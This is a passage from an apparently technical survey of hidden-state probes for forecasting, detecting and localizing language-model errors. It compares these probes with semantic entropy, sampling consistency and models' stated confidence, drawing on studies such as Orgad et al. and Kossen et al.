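The answer may also come from tokens that the probe doesn't look at. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and Phi-2 on 1,209 factual questions, with and without a short text that contained the answer. With the text present, the last position drew much less information from the subject of the question. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%, while blocking its attention to the answer in the text lowered it by 20% in Llama 2 and 25%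 in Phi-2. A SAT Probe trained on questions without documents might wrongly predict an error here, because the model would attend little to the constraint while copying the right answer from the text.

More attention to the context does not always go with accuracy. In Lookback Lens, a higher lookback ratio predicted supported text for some heads and unsupported text for others. When Chuang and colleagues moved from questions to summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive weights gave an AUROC of 0.754, the 100 with the most negative weights gave 0.744, and all the heads together gave 0.853. They suggest that the heads with negative weights may keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written.

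A model can attend strongly to a constraint and still violate it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found such errors and acknowledge that attention doesn't explain them. A model could attend strongly to both "Ernest Hemingway" and "1923–1939" and still name *The Old Man and the Sea*, because it associates that book so strongly with the author. Similarly, in the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied, the model uses the right part of the question but retrieves the wrong fact. As one would expect, attention to the subject's name detected these errors poorly.

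## Locating the error once the answer has begun

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked Mistral 7B Instruct 30 times which letter appears in none of the 50 US state names. The model correctly answered Q 15 times and incorrectly answered X, which appears in "Texas", the other 15. A probe at the last prompt token can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, but a probe that reads the hidden states after the model has written "Q" or "X" might.

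Work on errors covers three tasks that are easy to confuse:

| Task | What the probe reads | What it has to output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The question | The chance that the coming answer will be wrong |
| Detection | The question and the answer | Whether this particular answer is wrong |
| Localization | The question and a long solution with a wrong result | The step at which the solution went wrong |

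A probe can predict errors well by recognizing hard questions, yet be unable to distinguish the answer Q from the answer X on the letter question. Another probe could detect wrong answers to that question perfectly, although nobody could have predicted beforehand which attempts would fail.

### Exact answer tokens

Chat models usually put the answer inside a longer reply, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Most earlier detectors read the last token of the reply, which may come long after the answer. Orgad and colleagues instead read the exact answer tokens, which in this reply are the tokens of "Hartford". These are the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what comes afterward.

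They found these tokens as follows:

1. If a question has a small fixed set of possible answers, simple rules find the answer in the reply.
2. For open questions, a text search looks for the reference answer in the reply.
3. If the search fails, Mistral 7B Instruct reads the question and the reply and copies out the short answer. It gets up to five tries to produce text that really occurs in the reply.
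4. If no try succeeds, the researchers discard the question.

They then trained linear probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, and compared the probes at every token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model began to write, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again near the end of the reply, but not as high. The early dip is presumably because the hidden states in a phrase like "The capital of" are mostly used to predict the next routine word.

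The table gives AUROCs for the two chat models. The WinoBias task is to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, and the math questions are word problems.

| Model | Dataset | End of question | End of reply | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
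| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | WinoBias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Moving from the end of the question to the exact answer raises the AUROC most in mathematics, by 0.20 to 0.23, which makes sense if the model does much of its calculation while it writes. On trivia, the rise is only 0.06 to 0.09, so much of the information is there before the reply starts. The end of the question sometimes gives better predictions than the exact answer, as it did for the base version of Mistral 7B on a test of logical inference (0.88 compared with 0.84).

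Focusing on the exact answer tokens also helped much simpler detectors. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, the lowest token probability in the reply had an AUROC of 0.59. Using only the tokens in the exact answer raised the AUROC to 0.74. For the base version, the same measure reached 0.85, slightly above the probe's 0.84.

The procedure for finding the tokens may have inflated the gains on open questions. The text search looks for the reference answer, so it mostly finds right answers, and the extracting model handles most of the wrong ones. If the extracting model tends to copy a longer phrase, such as "New Haven, Connecticut" instead of "New Haven", a probe could partly learn which method chose the token. A deployed system has no reference answer, so it would need to use the extracting model every time. Extraction seems reliable enough, as the four models succeeded on 95 to 99% of their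 own replies in a test on 1,000 trivia questions.

### Kinds of error across repeated answers

The letter question produces one kind of error, in which a right and a wrong answer compete. When asked a different question, which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral 7B Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by the pattern of 30 sampled answers, then trained probes to identify each pattern from the hidden states of a single greedy answer. The AUROCs are ranges over the four models.

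| Pattern | Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | At least half the replies decline | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are right | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, with counts within 5 of each other | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

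The probes were quite good at identifying questions that produced many different answers, but poor at identifying those that repeatedly produced the same wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues found a similar gap between unassociated and associated errors, though Orgad and colleagues didn't check whether misleading associations caused the repeated errors.

AUROCs for persistent errors are much higher on WinoBias, at 0.79 to 0.90, but the probe is probably just detecting whether the answer is right. WinoBias offers only two possible answers, so a question that isn't consistently correct is usually consistently incorrect. For three of the four models, the AUROCs for these two patterns differ by at most 0.01.

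Orgad and colleagues also used their correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question. On trivia questions that Mistral 7B Instruct usually got wrong but answered correctly at least once, choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by up to 30 to 40 percentage points. This made little difference on questions the model already mostly got right. Question difficulty can't explain the improvement, because the probe chose among answers to the same question. The size of the gain is less informative, because these questions can't be identified without knowing the right answers.

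### Limited transfer across skills

A probe trained on trivia might detect a general signal of error or one specific to trivia. To find out which, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of the ten datasets and tested them on the others. Two of their choices favored finding transfer. They reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked the answers exactly backward counted as a success, and they used the token and layer that worked best for the test dataset.

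Most probes scored above 0.5, but they rarely beat a detector that needed no training and used the lowest raw output score of any exact answer token. The exceptions were mostly probes transferred between datasets that call for similar skills, for example among three sets of factual questions or among three sets that test common-sense reasoning.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truth instead of a universal one. Their results fit this view, but each probe could also have learned features specific to its dataset and missed a signal shared by all the datasets. The trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which was read before the answer, had a similar limit.

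### Signals anchored in the question or the answer

The hidden state of "Hartford" could indicate an error because of how the answer relates to the question, or because of something in the answer itself. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these possibilities in 12 models, using probes on answers to four sets of factual questions. They began by measuring how much each attention weight from the answer to the question mattered to the probe:

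saliency = |A · ∂L/∂A|

Here A is the attention weight, L is the probe's loss, and ∂L/∂A is how quickly the loss changes with the weight. The values formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign of two mechanisms and tested the idea with three interventions:

- They blocked attention from all later tokens to the subject and property in the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". If the probe's verdict on the answer changed, they called the case question-anchored. Otherwise, they called it answer-anchored.
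- They replaced the subject with one from another question, using only cases where the model's answer had been right. The probe's verdict changed much more often in question-anchored cases.
- They removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's predictions shifted substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular entities and had more accurate answers, while answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that models rely on the link between question and answer for facts they have learned well, and on patterns in their own answer when they lack the fact.

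There is a simpler explanation for much of this. Suppose a probe labels 60 of 100 answers as correct, and blocking the question makes it label all 100 as incorrect. The 60 answers whose labels changed would count as question-anchored and the other 40 as answer-anchored. The question-anchored answers would then be more accurate and involve better-known entities only because the probe had originally labeled them as correct. This could also produce the results of the other two interventions. To test this explanation, one could compare the two groups separately among answers the probe originally labeled as correct and among those it originally labeled as incorrect.

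The saliency clusters don't depend on this classification, but they have a similar weakness. When a probe is already confident and right, small changes barely affect its loss, so saliency is near zero whatever the source of the signal. An answer may also restate the subject of the question, so removing the question doesn't remove the subject. In an example from the paper, the reply names Columbia and then mentions the South Carolina State House. There is good evidence that probes depend on the question more for some answers than for others, but weaker evidence that models have two separate mechanisms.

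Dividing the answers in this way improves detection. For Llama 3 8B, an ordinary probe had an average AUROC of 0.80 across the four datasets, and combining two ordinary probes gave 0.81. Combining two specialized probes, one for each group, gave 0.83, with a third probe setting the weight of each. Probes could also identify which pathway the model used, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93. Luo and colleagues describe the model as aware of its pathway on this basis, but the result shows only that the hidden states differ between the groups.

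A probe that reads only the question can't use either pathway as Luo and colleagues define them, because even the question-anchored signal depends on how the question relates to an answer already written. Cheang and colleagues' high scores on unassociated errors suggest that such a probe can still do well on obscure facts. Luo and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite, since the useful evidence for those facts is in the answer, but they didn't test this. A question-only probe still can't recognize when the model happens to write the right answer about an obscure person.

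### Where a chain of reasoning fails

A factual reply usually has one place where it can go wrong, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake was, or whether the model could have solved the problem at all. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether hidden states contain this information. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each write a total of 144,000 solutions to 35,854 hard mathematics problems.

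To find the point of failure, they divided each wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. They cut it off after selected steps, had the model continue from each cut several times, and recorded the share V(t) of continuations from step t that reached the right answer. They then calculated the best success rate at that step or any later one:

V*(t) = max over t′ ≥ t of V(t′)

The failing step is the first at which V*(t) is 0.1 or less. Suppose that eight continuations from each cut give these results:

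| Steps already written | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful continuations | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| V* | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

No continuation from step 2 succeeds, but three from step 4 do, so the solution wasn't lost at step 2. It fails at step 6. A failure is a capability gap if V* is at most 0.1 from the start, and a near miss if V* never falls that low. In a mid-solution failure, like the one in the table, the solution is recoverable at first but later becomes unrecoverable. Running the model again may fix a near miss, but is much less likely to fix a capability gap.

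#### Detecting that the solution is wrong

The main probe was a small network that read hidden states from two neighboring layers at every step of a finished solution. The researchers trained it only on whether the final answer was right. They counted a wrong solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Failure | Share of wrong solutions, 4B | Share of wrong solutions, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
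|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Mid-solution failure | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

These miss rates are partly explained by the model's high accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model got about 83% of its solutions right, so a calibrated probe's estimate that a solution is correct falls below 50% only when there is strong evidence of an error.

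The probe was more likely to miss a mid-solution failure than a near miss, even after adjustment for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the success rate from the start. The adjusted difference was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model but only 3.7 points for the smaller one. The ordering of the two failure types also depends on how researchers train the probe. A probe trained on the success rates of continuations, using the same hidden states, gave mid-solution failures lower scores than near misses.

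Overall, the main probe detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A baseline using eleven features of the text, such as how often the solution checks or revises its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues decided beforehand that a probe must beat its baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this one did not. But adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, which closes 17 to 18% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. This is close to what Li and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions.

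Subhnil and colleagues also tried to distinguish capability gaps from mid-solution failures once a solution had ended incorrectly. For the larger model, a classifier on ordinary hidden states had an AUROC of 0.65, slightly below the best baseline's 0.67. A classifier on transcoder features, which resemble SAE latents but come from a network trained to imitate a feedforward block, reached 0.72. For the smaller model, the transcoder classifier scored 0.67 and the best baseline 0.62.

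#### Locating the failing step

Failing steps tend to come late, about 70 to 75% of the way through the solution. The baseline for localization therefore uses only L, the number of steps:

predicted step = round(f · (L − 1))

The researchers fit f on other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule predicts step 15 as the failing step in any 21-step solution. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the actual one.

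They compared this rule with several probes. The pointer probe took the whole solution as input and was trained directly on labeled failing steps. The value probe was trained to predict the success rates of continuations. The final-answer probe was trained only on whether the answer was right, and its predicted failing step was where its estimate dropped most. The ranges for the value and final-answer probes on the 4B model cover two sets of inputs.

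| Probe | Model | Probe hits | Length rule hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value | 4B | 34–36% | 48.1% |
| Final-answer | 4B | 30–34% | 48.1% |
| Value | 8B | 40–43% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe didn't beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. The final-answer probe provides the most direct evidence that detection doesn't imply localization, because it learned to predict whether the final answer was correct but did much worse than the length rule at finding the failing step. The main probe's estimates also changed very little at the failing step. They were half a percentage point lower there than at similarly placed steps for the larger model, with no clear difference for the smaller one. Localization doesn't imply detection either, since the length rule comes close to the failing step in nearly half of these solutions but predicts a failing step for every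 solution, including correct ones.

Averaging five pointer probes did slightly better than the length rule. The gain was 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) with one training setup and 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.0) with another. The hidden states may therefore contain a little information about the failing step beyond what length provides.

Two problems make the negative result less conclusive. An alignment error made the probes read each step's hidden states at or before the step's last token, and in about half of the solutions the final step's reading came from an earlier step. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that the token position could matter a lot, since moving to the right token raised the AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct on math from 0.74 to 0.92. The labels are also noisy, because they depend on only 4 to 16 continuations from each cut. Two rounds of labeling disagreed about the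 type of failure in 84 of 815 solutions. Subhnil and colleagues think the label noise is the bigger problem.

Localization can also mean finding the first invalid step, which may not be the step after which the model can no longer recover. For example, a model may make a sign error at step 3, correct it at step 5 and become unable to recover only after step 9. Subhnil and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that had some success in finding invalid steps, one using the geometry of hidden states and the other using maps of the model's internal computation. Neither study shows that its method can also find the step after which the model can no longer recover.

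## Comparison with consistency across sampled answers

Sampling consistency is how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The 30 answers that Orgad and colleagues sampled for one question, for example, contain some information about whether the model knows the fact, even without a probe. Measuring consistency only requires querying the model, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

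### Semantic entropy

A consistency check has to ignore differences in wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by grouping answers by meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model.
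3. Take the fraction p(k) of answers in each group k and compute

H = −Σ p(k) · ln p(k)

Suppose a model answers the question about Thabo Mbeki's birth year with 1942 seven times, 1940 twice and 1943 once. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different years would give the maximum of 2.30. If the model gives the wrong year, 1940, all ten times, the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers.

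The formula measures how spread out the answers are, regardless of which one is true. If the model had given 1940 seven times and the correct 1942 twice, the entropy would still be 0.80, although the share of wrong answers would have risen from 0.3 to 0.8. Entropy predicts errors only because a model that lacks a fact often guesses differently each time.

The result also depends on how the answers are sampled and grouped. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that too much diversity in sampling inflates the entropy, while too little can hide real inconsistencies. It recommends computing a separate entropy for each claim in a summary with many claims. Programs need a different test of equivalence, and *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups them by what they do rather than by the text of their code.

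### The cost of ten answers

Generating ten sampled answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them can take up to 45 pairwise comparisons. A pre-answer probe only needs the forward pass over the prompt up to the layer it reads. At the speed Ji and colleagues measured, generating ten responses one after another would take 34 seconds, while their network's prediction took a small fraction of a second. Generating the responses in parallel is faster, but the model still has to produce every token.

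*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method and matches earlier performance with 41% fewer generations on average, or about six instead of ten. That still takes far more compute than running a probe, but a probe has to be trained first and may need retraining for a new model or a new kind of question.

### Probes trained on entropy

Kossen and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy, aiming to get most of the benefit of sampling without the extra computation. For each training question, they saved the hidden states from a greedy answer, sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy of those samples. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the cutoff that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and trained a logistic regression to predict these labels from the hidden states.

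The labels require no reference answers, so they work with any collection of questions. The soft-target probes of Miftakhova and Zaytsev also learn from ten samples, but someone has to grade each sample.

The probes read either the last prompt token or the last token of the answer before its end marker. Kossen and colleagues tested them on four question-answering datasets, with short answers from four models and sentence-length answers from two 70-billion-parameter models.

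Near the end of short answers, the probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse at the last prompt token, before the model had answered, because entropy describes the model's whole distribution of answers, which the prompt already determines, whereas the correctness of one sampled answer also depends on chance.

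Some of the highest scores are on BioASQ, a dataset with many yes–no questions. The entropy of these questions can't exceed 0.69 nats if every answer is yes or no. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe could do well on BioASQ just by recognizing them.

They also added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which reduced the average entropy for Llama 2 7B from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy fell too, although its training questions had no passages. This is good evidence that the probe uses more than the question's topic. Adding passages that don't contain the answer would be a useful further test, since the probe might be responding only to the presence of a passage.

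#### Entropy labels and accuracy labels

Kossen and colleagues then compared how the entropy probes detected wrong answers with how accuracy probes did, which are trained directly on labels marking each answer as right or wrong.

On the datasets used for training, the entropy probes and accuracy probes did about equally well. The entropy probes' average AUROC ranged from 2.0 points (0.020) below that of the accuracy probes to 2.8 points above it. In the more detailed results for Llama 2 7B, accuracy probes did better at most layers on every dataset except Natural Questions.

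On datasets the probes weren't trained on, entropy probes did better in all six combinations of model and answer length, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers did better still.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Entropy is a property of the model, so its hidden states may represent it more directly than they represent whether an answer matches an outside reference. An accuracy probe may also learn which topics the model is good at in the training data, which is little help on other data.

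The second explanation fits the failures of transfer in earlier sections, but probes trained on accuracy labels don't always transfer badly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction from right and wrong trivia answers, and it worked fairly well on birth years and cities. They used a simple difference between averages, whereas Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five layers, so each Llama 2 7B probe had to learn 20,480 weights from about 2,000 examples. A simpler accuracy probe might have transferred better.

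The short-answer transfer results were also measured at the end of the answer, so they don't establish that entropy labels have the same advantage before the model has written anything.

### Later comparisons

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) confirm in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that hidden states at the end of the prompt contain information about entropy. They trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using factual and mathematical questions. At the best layer, the probes separated high from low entropy with an average AUROC of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematical ones.

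The signal on factual questions often appeared within the first two layers, but a classifier that only counted the question's words matched or beat the early probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset. At their best layers, the probes beat word counts in all 11, by 0.04 to 0.13. Those margins are probably inflated, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the best of 21 depths and had already excluded combinations in which no probe beat the word counts.

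The probe was also compared with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a right answer and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. It improves with resolution, the extent to which questions given different probabilities have different success rates, and gets worse with calibration error.

| Signal | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
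|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.147 |
| Probe on the prompt | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.152 |

Sampling separated right from wrong answers better, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that semantic entropy is better at ranking answers than at giving exact probabilities, and that its benefit varies between datasets.

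The probe in this comparison was trained on entropy labels, so it approximates the signal it is compared with, using less compute. The small gap in Brier score suggests that the approximation is quite good, but the comparison doesn't test sampling against a probe trained on correctness.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, and the probe does better. The benchmark runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and the table gives average AUROCs for question answering. The probe is a classifier of the kind Azaria and Mitchell used, applied to the hidden states of the finished answer. The other three methods use five samples. SelfCheckGPT tests whether the samples support or contradict the main answer, and lexical similarity compares their wording.

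| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The classifier had labeled examples from each dataset it was tested on, while the sampling methods had none. Kossen and colleagues found that sampling did better when they tested probes on new datasets, so the two results are compatible. A probe is probably the better choice when the questions are familiar and graded answers are available, and sampling when they aren't.

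The semantic entropy scores are also unusually low. The averages include multiple-choice questions and questions about supplied passages, and five samples give a coarser estimate than ten. It's hard to say how much of the difference these factors explain.

### Consistent answers that a probe flags

Mistral 7B Instruct answered the question about the Welsh World Heritage town with "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30, so its answers have an entropy of only 0.15. Its answers to the question about the missing letter, 15 right and 15 wrong, have an entropy of 0.69. Judged by entropy, the town question therefore looks much safer, although the model nearly always gets it wrong.

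Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. They tested detectors on these errors and on inconsistent ones, using trivia and science questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
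|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The definition nearly guarantees that semantic entropy fails. If the entropy were computed from the same 15 samples, every error would have an entropy of 0 and no correct answer could score lower, so the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.5. The probes' scores are more informative, but they are inflated because each probe was trained on the same kind of error it had to detect. A probe trained on ordinary errors might miss more of these.

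These probes read the finished answer, but Wang's pre-answer probes also did better than chance on financial questions when all the samples agreed. So a flag on a consistent answer deserves attention. The model may have retrieved a misleading association, as in Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations, or it may make the same miscalculation every time. The flag could also be a false alarm from a probe that responds to difficult questions.

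Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama, inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, while the frequency of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistency checks therefore miss a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

An entropy probe should also miss errors that the model repeats across samples, since a perfect one would assign low risk to every repeated answer. If repeated errors are the main concern, this is a reason to train probes on accuracy labels instead, even if those probes transfer less well.

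### Scattered answers that a probe passes

Entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. If a model asked for a composite number gives ten different ones, the entropy is 2.30 and every answer is right. The grouping step can also split one answer into several, for example if the judging model treats a town and its surrounding county as different places. In such cases, a probe that predicts a correct answer may be right despite the high entropy.

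But the probe may also have detected that the subject was familiar without detecting that the particular fact was missing. Brzezinka compared semantic entropy from five samples with his untrained measures of feedforward activity. Entropy was worse at separating famous from invented athletes, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83, but better at separating correct from incorrect answers. A model's internal activity can match that for a familiar name even when the model gives a different false achievement each time, and in that case comparing the samples is a better way to detect the error.

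### Combining the two

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines semantic entropy from ten samples with a correctness probe at the last prompt token. A logistic regression on the two scores gives

risk = σ(a · H + b · r + c)

where H is the entropy, r is the probe's estimate of the risk, and a, b and c are fitted on training questions. With the invented values a = 1.2, b = 4 and c = −3, the combined risk is:

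| | Entropy 0 | Entropy 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's risk 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe's risk 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

When the signals disagree, the combined risk falls in the middle. With a cutoff of 0.5, a system would decline to give an answer that is consistent across samples but flagged by the hidden-state signal, and would give one that varies across samples but isn't flagged.

Hidden-state signals can also be combined with semantic probability, the fraction of samples that share an answer's meaning. In the Mbeki example, the semantic probability is 0.7 for the answer 1942 and 0.1 for 1943, whereas the entropy is 0.80 for both. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies the role of semantic probability in a detector that reads the hidden states of individual answer tokens.

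The gains from combining hidden states with agreement between samples seem to depend on how much that agreement leaves unexplained. In Li, Ma and Wang's security tasks, where the baseline already included agreement between samples, adding hidden states improved prediction slightly on multiple-choice questions and hardly at all on recall.

Combining sampling with other output signals can also help, but doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, replace the probabilities in semantic entropy with the model's raw output scores and report better detection in cases where entropy fails. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic groups with token probabilities from all the samples, but reports that consistent, confident errors are still hard to identify.

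For self-consistent errors, a second model may be more useful than more samples. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. They had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and averaged that probe's score with the score from a probe on the answering model's hidden states. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. In one test, with answers from Qwen2.5 7B and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe zero weight.

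## Comparison with the confidence a model states

Asking a model how confident it is takes one short reply, so it uses less compute than sampling ten answers. Like sampling, it works on models whose weights are private. A user can ask before the model answers ("Can you answer this correctly?") or afterward ("How confident are you in that answer?"). A judgment made before answering is based only on the question, like a pre-answer probe's prediction, while a rating made afterward can also take the answer into account.

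Hidden-state signals and stated confidence both differ from the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence ratings with these probabilities in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. When the scores were averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Models therefore tend to give higher ratings in settings where their token probabilities are higher, but this is little help in deciding which individual answers to trust. Part of the problem is that the ratings often bunch together near the top of the scale, so they vary too little to track the probabilities closely.

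### A model that always says 95%

Like a probe's scores, confidence ratings can separate right from wrong answers (discrimination, which AUROC measures) without matching the actual rate of correct answers (calibration). The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers with similar ratings and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

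Here n(b) is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The table shows four ways it might rate its answers. Answers with the same rating form a group.

| Stated confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% on every right answer, 90% on every wrong one | 1.00 | 0.39 |
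| 80% on 50 answers (40 right), 40% on the other 50 (20 right) | 0.71 | 0 |

The model whose stated confidence is always 95% is poorly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help find the errors. A constant 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors either. The third model has the worst calibration, yet a cutoff between 90% and 95% would catch every error.

Some real models are close to the first row. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked the chat version of Gemma 3 4B to answer 1,000 trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer. The model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% of the questions right. The AUROC of its ratings was 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the probabilities of the first token and 0.805 for a probe at the end of the answer.

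Training a model to follow instructions seems to make calibration worse. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence had an average expected calibration error of 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in their base versions.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If hidden states predict errors better than a model's ratings do, the ratings may depend on something else. Miao and Ungar investigated this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each model only for an answer in one prompt, and in another asked it to rate its chance of answering correctly from 0 to 100 without attempting the question. They then trained linear probes at the last prompt token, one to predict the model's accuracy over 50 samples and the other to predict its stated confidence.

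In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions (R² = 0.55), and the confidence probe explained up to 85%. The cosine similarity between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the vectors were almost at right angles.

A cosine similarity near zero between the two probes is by itself weak evidence that the two signals are separate. This model's hidden states have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in such a large space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Perpendicular probes can also give the same scores. If two entries of a hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first will agree perfectly with one that uses only the second, even though their weight vectors are perpendicular.

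Miao and Ungar ran further tests that mostly answer this objection. They found ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, instead of one. The accuracy directions explained at most about 6% of the variance in stated confidence, and the confidence directions explained no more of the variance in accuracy. Removing all ten accuracy directions from the hidden states left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its original R², and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%. However, the accuracy signal was weak in these tests, where the accuracy directions explained only 17 to 28% of the variance in accuracy beyond what the two sets shared.

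Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is a failure to read out information the model already has. The geometry of the probes fits this account but doesn't establish it. If a model's confidence ratings barely track its accuracy, for whatever reason, the best predictors of each will have little in common. The accuracy probe may also mostly detect how hard a question is, as other pre-answer probes do.

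#### Asking for a rating and a solution together

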